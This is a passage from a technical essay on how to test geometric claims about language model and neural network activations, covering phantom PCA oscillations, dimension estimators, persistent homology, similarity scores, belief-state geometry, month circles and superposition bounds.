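and PCA returns both the response and its rate of change, as if the cells carried two signals. Max Shinn calls the wave-like components that arise in these ways "phantom oscillations". *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), an interpretability study that checked its own plots for them, describes their signature. Each component has a different frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. In an evenly spaced circle, by contrast, the two leading components have the same frequency and equal variance. The random walk's first component has four times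 the variance of its second.

### A loop or an open curve?

Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, plotted activations for the days of the week and the months, and found circles in the two leading components at many layers. An open curve from January to December can look much the same in such a plot, like a circle with a piece missing, and with only twelve points the gap is easy to overlook. It is safer to compare distances in the full activation space. On a loop, December should be about as far from January as any other month is from the next. These are the distances for four ideal arrangements, with the distance between ordinary neighbours set to 1:

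| Arrangement of the months | Neighbours | Six months apart | December to January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced circle | 1 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Random walk | 1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Straight line | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| No order at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The distance from December to January distinguishes the circle from the two open curves. The test also needs the distances between months half a year apart, because twelve unrelated months would otherwise pass as a circle.

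Noise makes an open curve look more like a loop. A researcher estimates each month's position by averaging over prompts, and the remaining error adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. In the random walk, the squared distance is 1 between neighbouring months and 11 between December and January. If the error adds 10 to both, they become 11 and 21, and the ratio of the distances falls from 3.3 to 1.4. To remove this bias, the researcher can split the prompts into two halves, compute the difference between two months in each half, and take the dot product of the two differences. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, they add nothing to the dot product on average.

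The researcher also needs a threshold for rejecting the loop. A reasonable one would be a distance from December to January more than twice the median of the other eleven distances between neighboring months, with an interval for that ratio from resampling the prompts. Being the largest of the twelve distances isn't enough, because even a real loop has slightly uneven gaps, and the largest would fall between December and January one time in twelve by chance.

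A loop of separate points can pass this test without being a continuous circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) found that activations for the weekdays form seven clusters with empty arcs between them. Putting the weekdays in different contexts moved the whole arrangement but didn't fill the gaps. This supports a cyclic order of seven places, but not the stronger claim that the model uses every angle on the circle.

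### How many dimensions the activations fill

A common measure of dimension is the *participation ratio*. If the cloud has variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ along its principal components, then

$$\gamma = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_n^2}$$

If ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, $\gamma$ is 10. A tiny eleventh variance would raise the rank to 11 but hardly change $\gamma$, so researchers also call $\gamma$ the effective dimension.

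The effective dimension $\gamma$ can be far below the number of coordinates, because activations are usually *anisotropic*, meaning that a few directions carry most of the variance. *GeoLAN* (Pan and Woodard, 2026) describes the embeddings of standard transformers as collapsing into a "narrow cone". In the matched-covariance baseline, cosines between random pairs of points from a centred cloud have a spread of roughly $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. If Gemma's activations had an effective dimension of 50, the spread would be 0.14, compared with 0.022 for an effective dimension of 2,048, and the largest cosine among 1,000 random pairs would be around 0.45, an angle of 63 degrees.

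The activations may also appear to form a cone because the cloud lies far from the origin. Suppose all activations share an average vector of length 3, and each deviates from it by a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. Two of them then have a dot product of about 9 and squared lengths of about 10, so their cosine is about 0.9 even though they share only the average. Subtracting the average removes this effect. A researcher can also remove the few largest components and check whether the reported angles stay about the same.

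The participation ratio is too low when the sample is small. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that for $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded neurons, the usual estimate follows approximately

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{estimate}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The formula includes the term $1/Q$ because neuroscientists record only some of the cells in a brain region. Researchers who study a language model have all its coordinates, so they can drop that term, but their estimate still depends on the number of prompts. With a true dimension of 200, the formula gives 67 for 100 prompts, 167 for 1,000 and 196 for 10,000. Someone who collected 100 prompts about deception and 1,000 about cooking could conclude that deception occupies a much smaller space, when only the sample sizes differ. The error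 also changes the spread of cosines expected by chance, which is 0.12 for a dimension of 67 and 0.07 for the true dimension of 200.

Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in the calculation that multiply an input's activation by itself, so their corrected estimator averages only terms that combine different inputs. They can also correct for noise if they have two recordings of each input. A language model gives the same activations each time it reads the same text, apart from rounding, but two paraphrases of each prompt could serve as the two recordings, with incidental wording as the noise. An easier check is to repeat the measurement on half of the prompts and see whether the measured dimension drops.

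### A power law in the mouse brain

Neuroscientists have already had to revise a prominent geometric result because of such errors. Stringer and colleagues (2019) reported in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* that in mice looking at natural images, the variance of the $n$th component is proportional to $1/n$. According to their theory, if the variances fell off more slowly, similar images would produce very different responses, and if they fell off faster, the cortex would waste capacity. An exponent of 1 would be exactly the best compromise.

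The data were the responses of about 10,000 neurons to about 2,800 images, each shown twice. Stringer and colleagues found the components from one set of responses and then measured how much variance the two presentations shared along them. This removes noise from the variances but not from the components' directions. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed the problem on artificial data that resembled the recordings but had a known exponent. The original method gave exponents that were too low, while theirs recovered the right one. Their method estimates averages of powers of the variances, for which unbiased formulas exist, and then fits a curve to them.

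On the real recordings, the new method gave two power laws instead of one, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest. The results were similar across all seven recordings. An exponent of 1.2 still meets the theory's smoothness requirement because it is above 1, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that the cortex sits exactly at that limit.

The cortex had more dimensions than a $1/n$ law would give by one measure and fewer by another. Its participation ratio was 1.68 times the value under the law, but 357 components captured 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under the law. The participation ratio depends mostly on the ten largest components, which were more equal than expected, while the number of components needed depends on how fast the others shrink. The abstract of the version published in 2025 calls the representation "substantially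 lower-dimensional". Anyone predicting that misaligned behaviour lowers a model's dimension would therefore have to specify the measure, because otherwise the same data could both confirm and refute the prediction.

### Dimension from nearest neighbours

The participation ratio of a circle is 2, because the circle lies in a plane. For claims about manifolds, researchers usually want the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface, which for a circle is 1. A popular estimator called TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. On a $k$-dimensional surface, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^k$. It follows that the second neighbour is more than $x$ times as far away as the first with probability $x^{-k}$. The median ratio is 2 on a curve but only 1.07 in ten dimensions. If $\mu_i$ is the ratio for point $i$, the estimate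 is

$$\hat{k} = \frac{n}{\log\mu_1 + \dots + \log\mu_n}$$

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this estimator and a version that uses more neighbours to six language models, and found the highest dimension in the middle layers. The literature review in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that other researchers have linked hallucinated answers to higher intrinsic dimension. It also cites doubts about whether such estimates measure what they are supposed to.

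Before using TwoNN on real data, *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested it on artificial spheres of known dimension. To match the real data, each test used 500 points in a 32-dimensional space with slight noise. For a true dimension of 1, the estimate was 18.7. On a circle of radius one, 500 points are only about 0.013 apart, so noise of 0.05 hides the curve at the scale of nearest neighbours. The average error exceeded the 50% limit set beforehand, so the paper marked all its dimension estimates as unreliable and drew no conclusions from them. The check is easy to copy because it needs only artificial data with the same number of points, number of coordinates and amount of noise as the real data.

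Collecting more data doesn't necessarily improve an estimate of intrinsic dimension. As the sample grows, nearest neighbours move closer together, and the estimate describes ever finer detail, where noise dominates. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates* (2026) explains how the estimate can change with sample size even when all the points come from the same distribution. A researcher should therefore compute it for several sample sizes and look for a range where it stays roughly constant. *Less is More* (2025) did this for language models, varying the numbers of texts and tokens and the size of the neighbourhood, with five random seeds for the texts. The estimates stabilised as the samples grew, but stable estimates can still be wrong, so the check on artificial data is also needed.

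### Do token embeddings lie on a manifold?

Some smooth surface passes through any finite set of points, so a claim that embeddings lie on a manifold needs to limit how sharply the manifold may bend. Mathematicians express this limit using the *reach*, the largest distance from the surface within which every point has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has a reach of 5, because its centre is equally close to every point on the circle.

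In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the token embeddings of four language models lie on a manifold. For each token, they counted how many others lie within a distance $r$. The slope of this count against $r$ on a log-log plot is the local dimension. On a manifold with large enough reach, the slope should stay the same as $r$ grows, so a significant change is evidence against the hypothesis. They also tested for a looser structure called a fibre bundle, which allows the slope to fall as $r$ grows but not to rise.

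| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The dimension depends enormously on the radius, so a single figure for "the dimension of GPT2's embeddings" means very little. (The 4,096 for Llemma is simply its number of coordinates, and is probably a ceiling.)

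About one token in a thousand fails the test, fewer than the paper's title suggests. The significance threshold was also 0.001, so without a correction for multiple tests, chance alone would produce about 50 failures each in GPT2 and Pythia and 32 in each of the other models, close to the counts in the table. Robinson and colleagues say that their p-values account for multiple testing. The smallest p-value for each model is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷, which stays below 0.02 when multiplied by the number of tokens, so each model very likely has at least one failure that is not due to chance. The evidence against fibre bundles is weaker, with 19 failures in GPT2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia.

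One real exception refutes the claim that *all* of a model's token embeddings lie on a manifold with the assumed reach, but not the claim that nearly all of them do. The reach is hard to compute from data, so Robinson and colleagues estimated it by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If they overestimated it, the exceptions could be places where a manifold bends sharply.

The embeddings are the model's input, whereas a hypothesis about middle layers concerns the activations in those layers. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embeddings can persist into the output of a "generic" transformer. This result is a reason to repeat the test on later activations, but it doesn't establish what trained layers do.

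### Curvature and loops

Curvature is even more sensitive to noise than dimension is. The Menger curvature in the rewritten hypothesis about denied commissions, for example, is one over the radius of the circle through three successive points. In a random walk with steps of length $s$, successive steps are nearly perpendicular, so the three points form roughly a right triangle, and its hypotenuse, about $s\sqrt{2}$, is the circle's diameter. Random drift alone therefore produces a high curvature of about $\sqrt{2}/s$, which increases as the steps get smaller.

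A researcher can recognise this by dropping every second point and measuring the curvature again. A well-sampled smooth curve keeps nearly the same curvature, but a random walk's curvature falls by 29%, because the steps become $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. If the points instead jump around a fixed centre, dropping some of them doesn't change the curvature, but the path turns by about 120 degrees at each point, whereas a smooth curve with enough points turns only slightly. The number of points also matters. In the flow experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a deduction of eight steps gave only six curvature values.

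To find loops and holes, researchers use *persistent homology*. The method connects all pairs of points that are closer than some threshold and fills in every triangle whose three corners are connected. As the threshold rises, the method records when each loop appears and when triangles close it. For the evenly spaced circle of months, a loop appears at a threshold of 1 and closes at about 3.3. For the random walk, no loop appears, because December and January are the most distant pair. By the time they connect, all the other pairs have connected, and triangles fill the whole figure.

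Noisy clouds contain many small loops that close soon after they appear. *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) warns that longer-lived loops aren't automatically significant either, and calls for null models that suit the data. For activations, these could be Gaussian clouds with matched covariance. The loop's persistence also needs an error bar. The standard bootstrap, which resamples the points with replacement, has no theoretical guarantee for the usual form of persistent homology, so *Topological Periodicity Test (TopPT) via Confidence Bound of Time-Delay Embeddings* (2025) instead takes smaller subsamples and derives a confidence bound from their distances to the full sample.

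Recent work on language models shows that reporting such uncertainty is feasible, though nobody seems to have counted how many published studies do so. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) compares normal and adversarial inputs using 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations of each kind at every layer. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) gives 95% intervals for its effect sizes and shuffles the order of training checkpoints to test whether a burst of change early in training could be due to chance. It also compares the topological results with simpler statistics, such as the average distance between points. If a simpler statistic shows the same change, there is little reason to attribute it to holes and loops.

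### When similarity scores miss a difference

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) tabulates the distances between all pairs of inputs in each of two networks and correlates the two tables. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does much the same with similarities. Both scores can be misleadingly high even after correction for chance.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They trained a second group with an extra penalty that pushed neurons with the same favourite digit to respond alike. Both groups got about 98.5% of the digits right, but in the second group the neurons fell into specialised clusters. Bertram and colleagues then compared each group with the ordinary networks, using 20 random seeds per group:

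| Score (1 = identical) | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein, applied to neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The first three scores didn't change significantly. The fourth, which treats each neuron as a point and compares how the neurons are arranged, fell. This was expected because the penalty was designed to rearrange the neurons, and it confirms that the manipulation worked.

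A two-neuron network shows how the other scores can miss this. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) for a three and (0, 1) for a seven, so that each neuron responds to one digit. Rotating both activations by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both digits. The distance between the activations is 1.41 in each case, so a score based on distances is the same for both networks.

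Ignoring rotations is appropriate for a claim about the residual stream, because a rotation there can be only a change of description. But inside an MLP, each neuron applies its own non-linear function, so rotating the neurons would change what the layer computes. The two groups of digit networks differed in more than description. On heavily blurred digits, accuracy was 31.8% in the ordinary networks and 28.2% in the clustered ones, a small difference that the scores did not reflect. In one layer, neurons with the same favourite digit were also much more strongly connected to one another in the clustered networks than in the ordinary ones.

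A high score may also come from a small part of a network. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues reproduced nearly the full score with a well-chosen 5% of the neurons, and for RSA and CKA even a random 5% was enough. They still consider the scores informative about what one can read out of a population for a given set of inputs.

Before relying on a similarity score, a researcher can test it on two networks that are known to differ in the respect that matters. If the score is still high, it can't support a claim that two other networks are alike in that respect. The high rank correlations that Koepke and colleagues found between language models are good evidence that the models place similar descriptions near each other, but they don't show whether the models use the same circuits to do it.

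## Predicting the shape before looking

Even an accurate measurement is weak evidence if the researcher searched for a shape and explained it afterwards. If a theory specifies the shape without using the activations, nobody can adjust the shape to fit the data, so a match is much less likely when the theory is false.

For such a test, the theory has to specify where in the model the shape should appear, as any geometric claim must, and also which points should form it and where each one belongs. Its prediction also has to differ from that of at least one rival theory. Several theories predict that the months form a ring, for example, so finding the ring doesn't tell us which of them is right.

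### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from *hidden Markov models*. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state, and can at best keep a probability for each state and revise the probabilities after every token. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities the *belief state*. They reasoned that a transformer needs the same information to predict well, so its residual stream should contain the belief state.

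Let $\eta$ be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After the observer sees $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

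One simple process endlessly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. We can write a belief about it as the probabilities that the next token is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose that a 1 arrives. The fixed 1 accounts for 1/3 of the probability, and the random bit comes after it. The random bit accounts for half of its 1/3, and the fixed 0 comes after it. If a 0 arrives next, the same reasoning applies to the new belief, so the two updates are

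$$\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)\;\xrightarrow{\;1\;}\;\frac{\left(\tfrac16,\,0,\,\tfrac13\right)}{\tfrac12}=\left(\tfrac13,\,0,\,\tfrac23\right)\;\xrightarrow{\;0\;}\;\frac{\left(\tfrac13,\,\tfrac13,\,0\right)}{\tfrac23}=\left(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,0\right)$$

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one of the three possibilities, and the last belief lies halfway along one edge.

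If the observer had seen 0 and then 1, the random bit would have to come next, and the belief would be (0, 0, 1), a corner. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The token after that is always 0 following "01" but is 0 only a quarter of the time following "10". A rival theory is that the network keeps only its prediction of the next token. Such a network would represent "10" and "01" the same way, whereas the belief theory predicts that their activations differ in a way that matches the two points in the triangle.

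### A fractal in the residual stream

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal inside the triangle, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. This pattern is unlikely to appear by accident. Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal belief $b$ for every input and recorded the 64 numbers $a$ in the final layer's residual stream. They used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that make $Wa + c$ as close as possible to $b$. The regression's output reproduced the fractal.

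A flexible enough regression might produce a fractal from any data, so controls are needed to rule this out. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the target was still the same fractal, but the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture and the random starting weights don't explain it. Since $W$ can be any matrix, the activations are only claimed to match the fractal up to an affine map, which implies nothing about their original angles or lengths.

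The fractal doesn't rule out the rival theory, because a network that kept only next-token predictions could produce a similar picture. In Mess3, different beliefs lead to different predictions, and the predictions have much the same geometry as the beliefs. Results from another process do distinguish the two theories. This process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, and many of its 36 possible beliefs share the same next-token prediction. The distances between beliefs as read from the network matched the distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched the distances between next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31.

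This comparison somewhat favours the belief theory, because the regression was fitted to the beliefs, but no regression could have separated beliefs that the network had merged. The theory was less successful at predicting where in the network the geometry would appear. It allows the final layer to lose these distinctions, since that layer only has to produce the next token. But no single layer contained the full geometry, which appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers into one long list. The theory hadn't predicted this, and a longer list gives the regression more freedom, so the shuffling control is even more important here than for Mess3.

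The theory doesn't require a network to represent the beliefs linearly either. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without doing so. A failed regression would have refuted only the claim that trained networks represent the beliefs linearly.

### From artificial sequences to ordinary text

The processes in these experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Nobody can write down the hidden states of English, let alone compute the ideal beliefs about them, so researchers who study natural language can only run part of the test.

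In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) worked without knowing the hidden states. He grouped the directions a sparse autoencoder had learned from Gemma-2-9B, fitted triangles and four-cornered figures to each group's activations, and kept the 13 best candidates. A triangle can arise just because different features cover different parts of it, so Levinson required that an activation's position among the corners predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 passed, either near the corners or in the interior. By the reported p-values, none of the three comparison groups of random directions passed.

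Three comparison groups are very few, though. If five of the 16 groups pass for reasons unrelated to how they were formed, all five will be among the 13 candidates 29% of the time. The study also had to search for triangles, because the theory didn't predict which ones should exist. A language model named the corners afterwards, in one case as third, first and second person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

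In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known process in ordinary prose. While the small model Gemma-2-2B wrote text, Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same, and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. Its activations predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. A control model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same test, so most of the score comes from recognising the current direction and only a little from learning the ring structure.

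Jerpelea also examined the average activation for each of the eight directions. These averages are fixed, unlike a belief, which is a point that moves as the model reads, and the belief theory alone doesn't predict how they should be arranged. In a PCA plot they formed a ring in the right order, but the ring was an artefact of the switches between directions. Just after a switch, the activations still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, and this pulls each average towards those of its neighbours. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the plot.

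Jerpelea then fitted a ring to the eight averages directly, in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best. In the control model, and in another trained on text written without steering, it ranked somewhere in the middle. Jerpelea turned to this method only after the first ring had failed, but the order to test was fixed in advance and the controls went through the same analysis, so this is good evidence that the ring is real, though faint. The true order explained 38% of the variance between the averages. A random order explains 29% on average, because a ring spans two of the seven dimensions that eight centred points can fill.

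### Circles from word counts

Engels and colleagues plotted circles of weekdays and months in 2024. A later theory can't predict that these circles exist, but it can derive them from something other than activations and predict new details. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived them from word counts, as Nava and Wyart did for hierarchies. Each pair of months has a score for how often the two words occur near each other, relative to chance. This score depends almost entirely on the interval between the months, so January and March score about the same as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*.

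The four seasons show why a circle follows. Suppose each season scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite one. Word2vec-style vectors approximately reproduce such scores as dot products. The squared distance between neighbouring seasons is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, and between opposite seasons it is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The seasons therefore form a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of $\sqrt 2$, so they lie on a circle in calendar order.

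With twelve months, the main components of month $m$ are

$$\left(a_1\cos\theta,\; a_1\sin\theta,\; a_2\cos 2\theta,\; a_2\sin 2\theta,\;\dots\right),\qquad \theta=\frac{2\pi m}{12}$$

The first two give the circle, and the next two go around twice a year. If the scores fall off exponentially with the interval, then for many evenly spaced points the amplitudes approach

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\pi^2n^2\sigma^2}}$$

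apart from a common factor, so a single number $\sigma$, estimated from the word counts, determines all their relative sizes. The predicted curves looked much like those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B. The overall scale was usually off.

For the years 1700 to 2020, the theory predicts an open curve whose coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. The years' word vectors followed this curve, with kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the large number of articles about the wars, which break the symmetry. The match is evidence for the theory mainly because the word counts determine the frequencies and amplitudes beforehand. Smooth oscillations alone wouldn't be strong evidence, because PCA also finds them in random walks. When $\sigma$ is large, the predicted amplitudes even fall off at the same rate as a random walk's.

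*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) measured more exactly how far the months depart from perfect symmetry, using month vectors computed from 17 million words of Wikipedia. Perfect symmetry implies equal variance along the circle's two axes, but the variances were 2.17 and 1.59, which makes the circle an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide. The word "may" occurred about six times as often as the other months because it is usually a verb. Keeping only the uses that looked like dates raised the match with the predicted vectors from 0.90 to 0.96. The correction is reasonable, but one of its rules kept "may" whenever it appeared next to another month, which itself adds to the co-occurrence of months.

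### Changing the text to break the circle

If the circle comes from how often months occur near one another, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues set every month-to-month count to its chance level, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order, in vectors of 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. This result refutes the simplest version of the explanation. Their fuller explanation is that the time of year affects many words, so that "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August", and these words give the month vectors their calendar order. In a smaller test, again without month-to-month counts, ten seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it.

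The circle may also depend on how many dimensions a model has. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to compress records of which words, out of 10,000, occur in a passage of Wikipedia. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle near seasonal words, because vectors that point in similar directions help to reconstruct words that occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas". With more dimensions, the month vectors became perpendicular and the circle faded, while the Roman numerals kept their order up to a higher number of dimensions. If the circles in language models have the same cause, they should weaken as models get wider, unless something else about training maintains them.

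On a rival account, a network forms a circle because its task requires one. Prieto and colleagues point out that networks trained on clock arithmetic arrange the numbers in circles even though every pair of numbers occurs together equally often. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, derive these circles from the rules of addition, in which order and grouping don't affect the sum. A language model has to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November, so its circle of months could have either origin.

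To help separate the two accounts, researchers could replace every month with the one six months away in a random half of the training documents. All intervals within a document would stay correct, so the model could still learn to count months, but December would now appear as often with "beach" as with "ski". The circle should become much weaker if it depends on seasonal words, but should remain if it depends on calendar arithmetic or on the months' co-occurrence with one another.

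Karkada and colleagues changed only the table of counts used to compute the word vectors and did not retrain a language model. The closest test on a transformer is Jerpelea's comparison of two corpora, in which replacing the switches between neighbours with random jumps removed the ring.

### How often two terms must occur together

Some theories predict where a shape will be absent. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how often the subject and object of a relation (such as "France" and "Paris") must occur together in the training text before a model represents the relation linearly. For each relation, they used eight examples to build one linear map from the subject's activation in a middle layer to the final activation that produces the object. They used the map to edit subjects' activations and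 counted how often the model's answer changed to the intended new object. They considered a relation almost perfectly linear if the edits succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training text, but only at 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 with that of the object alone. Relations were reliably linear once their pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues checked the OLMo models at eight stages of training and found that it didn't matter how early a relation reached the threshold.

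A rare relation with a good linear map would count against this claim as worded in the paper's conclusion, which says that frequencies below the threshold will not produce linear representations. It would not count against the wording in the abstract, which says that these representations form above the threshold "consistently (but not exclusively)". A frequent relation without a good linear map would count against both versions.

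A model can know a relation without representing it in this linear form, so better knowledge of common facts may not fully explain why frequency matters. For example, stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues derived the thresholds from the same relations that the thresholds describe, so the thresholds are predictions only for new relations and models. They did make one prediction across models. They used OLMo-7B to develop a method for estimating how often an object appears in the training text from measures of linearity, then applied it to GPT-J, which was trained on different text. The estimates were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% when they used the model's confidence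 and accuracy instead. Some of the errors were large. For Princess Diana, whose true count was 27,094, the method estimated 5,826 occurrences when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

All of this evidence is correlational. A direct test would be to add text to the training data until stars and constellations occurred together several thousand times, and then check whether a linear map appears. The added sentences would need varied wording so that the model learns the relation rather than a template.

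### How many features fit in a layer

Under the strong linear hypothesis, a model needs a direction for each feature, but it presumably uses far more features than its activations have dimensions. The proposed solution is *superposition*, in which the model fits the extra features in by using directions that are only roughly perpendicular. This works if few features are active at once, since each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others.

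Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved how much room this takes. In their setting there are $m$ features, at most $k$ of them are active in any text, and the activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. A linear probe has to read every feature to within an error $\varepsilon$, for every possible combination of $k$ active features. The smallest number of dimensions $d$ that allows this satisfies

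$$c_\varepsilon\,\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\;\le\; d\;\le\; C_\varepsilon\,k^2\log m$$

where $c_\varepsilon$ and $C_\varepsilon$ depend only on the permitted error. If the model could decode the features with a non-linear method, a multiple of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions would be enough. Reading them linearly is therefore much more expensive when many features are active. Adding a threshold and a simple non-linearity to each probe hardly reduces the cost.

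The upper bound comes from choosing random directions with no cosine between any two above $\varepsilon/k$, so that $k$ active features can disturb a reading by at most $\varepsilon$. Such directions exist once $d$ reaches about $4k^2\ln m/\varepsilon^2$. For a million features, with four active and a permitted error of 0.5 (the limit for telling 0 from 1), this is about 3,500 dimensions, fewer than a moderate-sized model has. A thousand times as many features would need about 5,300 dimensions, but a million features with eight active would need about 14,100.

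The theorem allows small angles between features. Suppose that "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.8, 0.6), which are 37 degrees apart. The probe (1, −4/3) reads "cat" perfectly with no interference from "happy", and the probe (0, 5/3) does the reverse. Each probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but Garg and colleagues prove that all the features can point in nearly the same direction. The features have to be nearly perpendicular to one another only if the directions and the probes all have lengths close to 1.

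The bound does rule out one trend. With a million features, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies the lower bound on the dimensions needed for linear decoding by about 40, while the number needed for non-linear decoding grows only about eightfold. If linear probes kept reading every combination accurately while the number of dimensions grew just eightfold, and this trend continued, it would contradict the bound. The theorem would still be true, but one of its assumptions would have to be false for these models, most likely that activations are sums of fixed feature directions. A single layer can't contradict the bound, because the theorem leaves $c_\varepsilon$ unspecified.

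An ordinary test set could produce such a trend by accident, because the bounds cover the worst combinations of features and most combinations are much easier. In 4,096 dimensions, the construction guarantees correct readings of a million features only when at most four are active. But if the directions and combinations are both random, 40 features can be active at once with a false reading in only about one text in five. Real text is easier still, because many combinations never occur and related features can make one another easier to recover. In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, the surnames of the Beatles were hard to recover alone but much easier when related words were present. To test the bound, a researcher would have to create difficult combinations, for example by adding together the directions that most disturb a particular probe.

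## Why a shape does not settle what is computed

If a theory predicts a shape in advance and a careful measurement finds it, this is strong evidence for the formation claim. But it may reveal little about the use claim, which is that the model's later computation relies on the shape.

Networks that compute the same function can arrange their activations in very different ways, as changes of coordinates show. Networks that arrange their activations in the same way can also compute different functions, because the later weights determine what happens to the activations. If both claims are true, nobody can infer the function from the geometry alone, or the geometry from the function alone. The steps of the computation are even harder to infer, since two networks may share a function and a geometry and still reach the answer through different steps.

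### Elephants in the hidden layer

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved both premises for two-layer linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$, which gives the hidden activation $h$, and then multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W_2$, which gives the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2\,W_1\,x=(W_2\,Q^{-1})(Q\,W_1)\,x$$

because $Q^{-1}Q$ cancels. As with any such change of coordinates, the outputs stay the same while the hidden activations change, here from $h$ to $Qh$.

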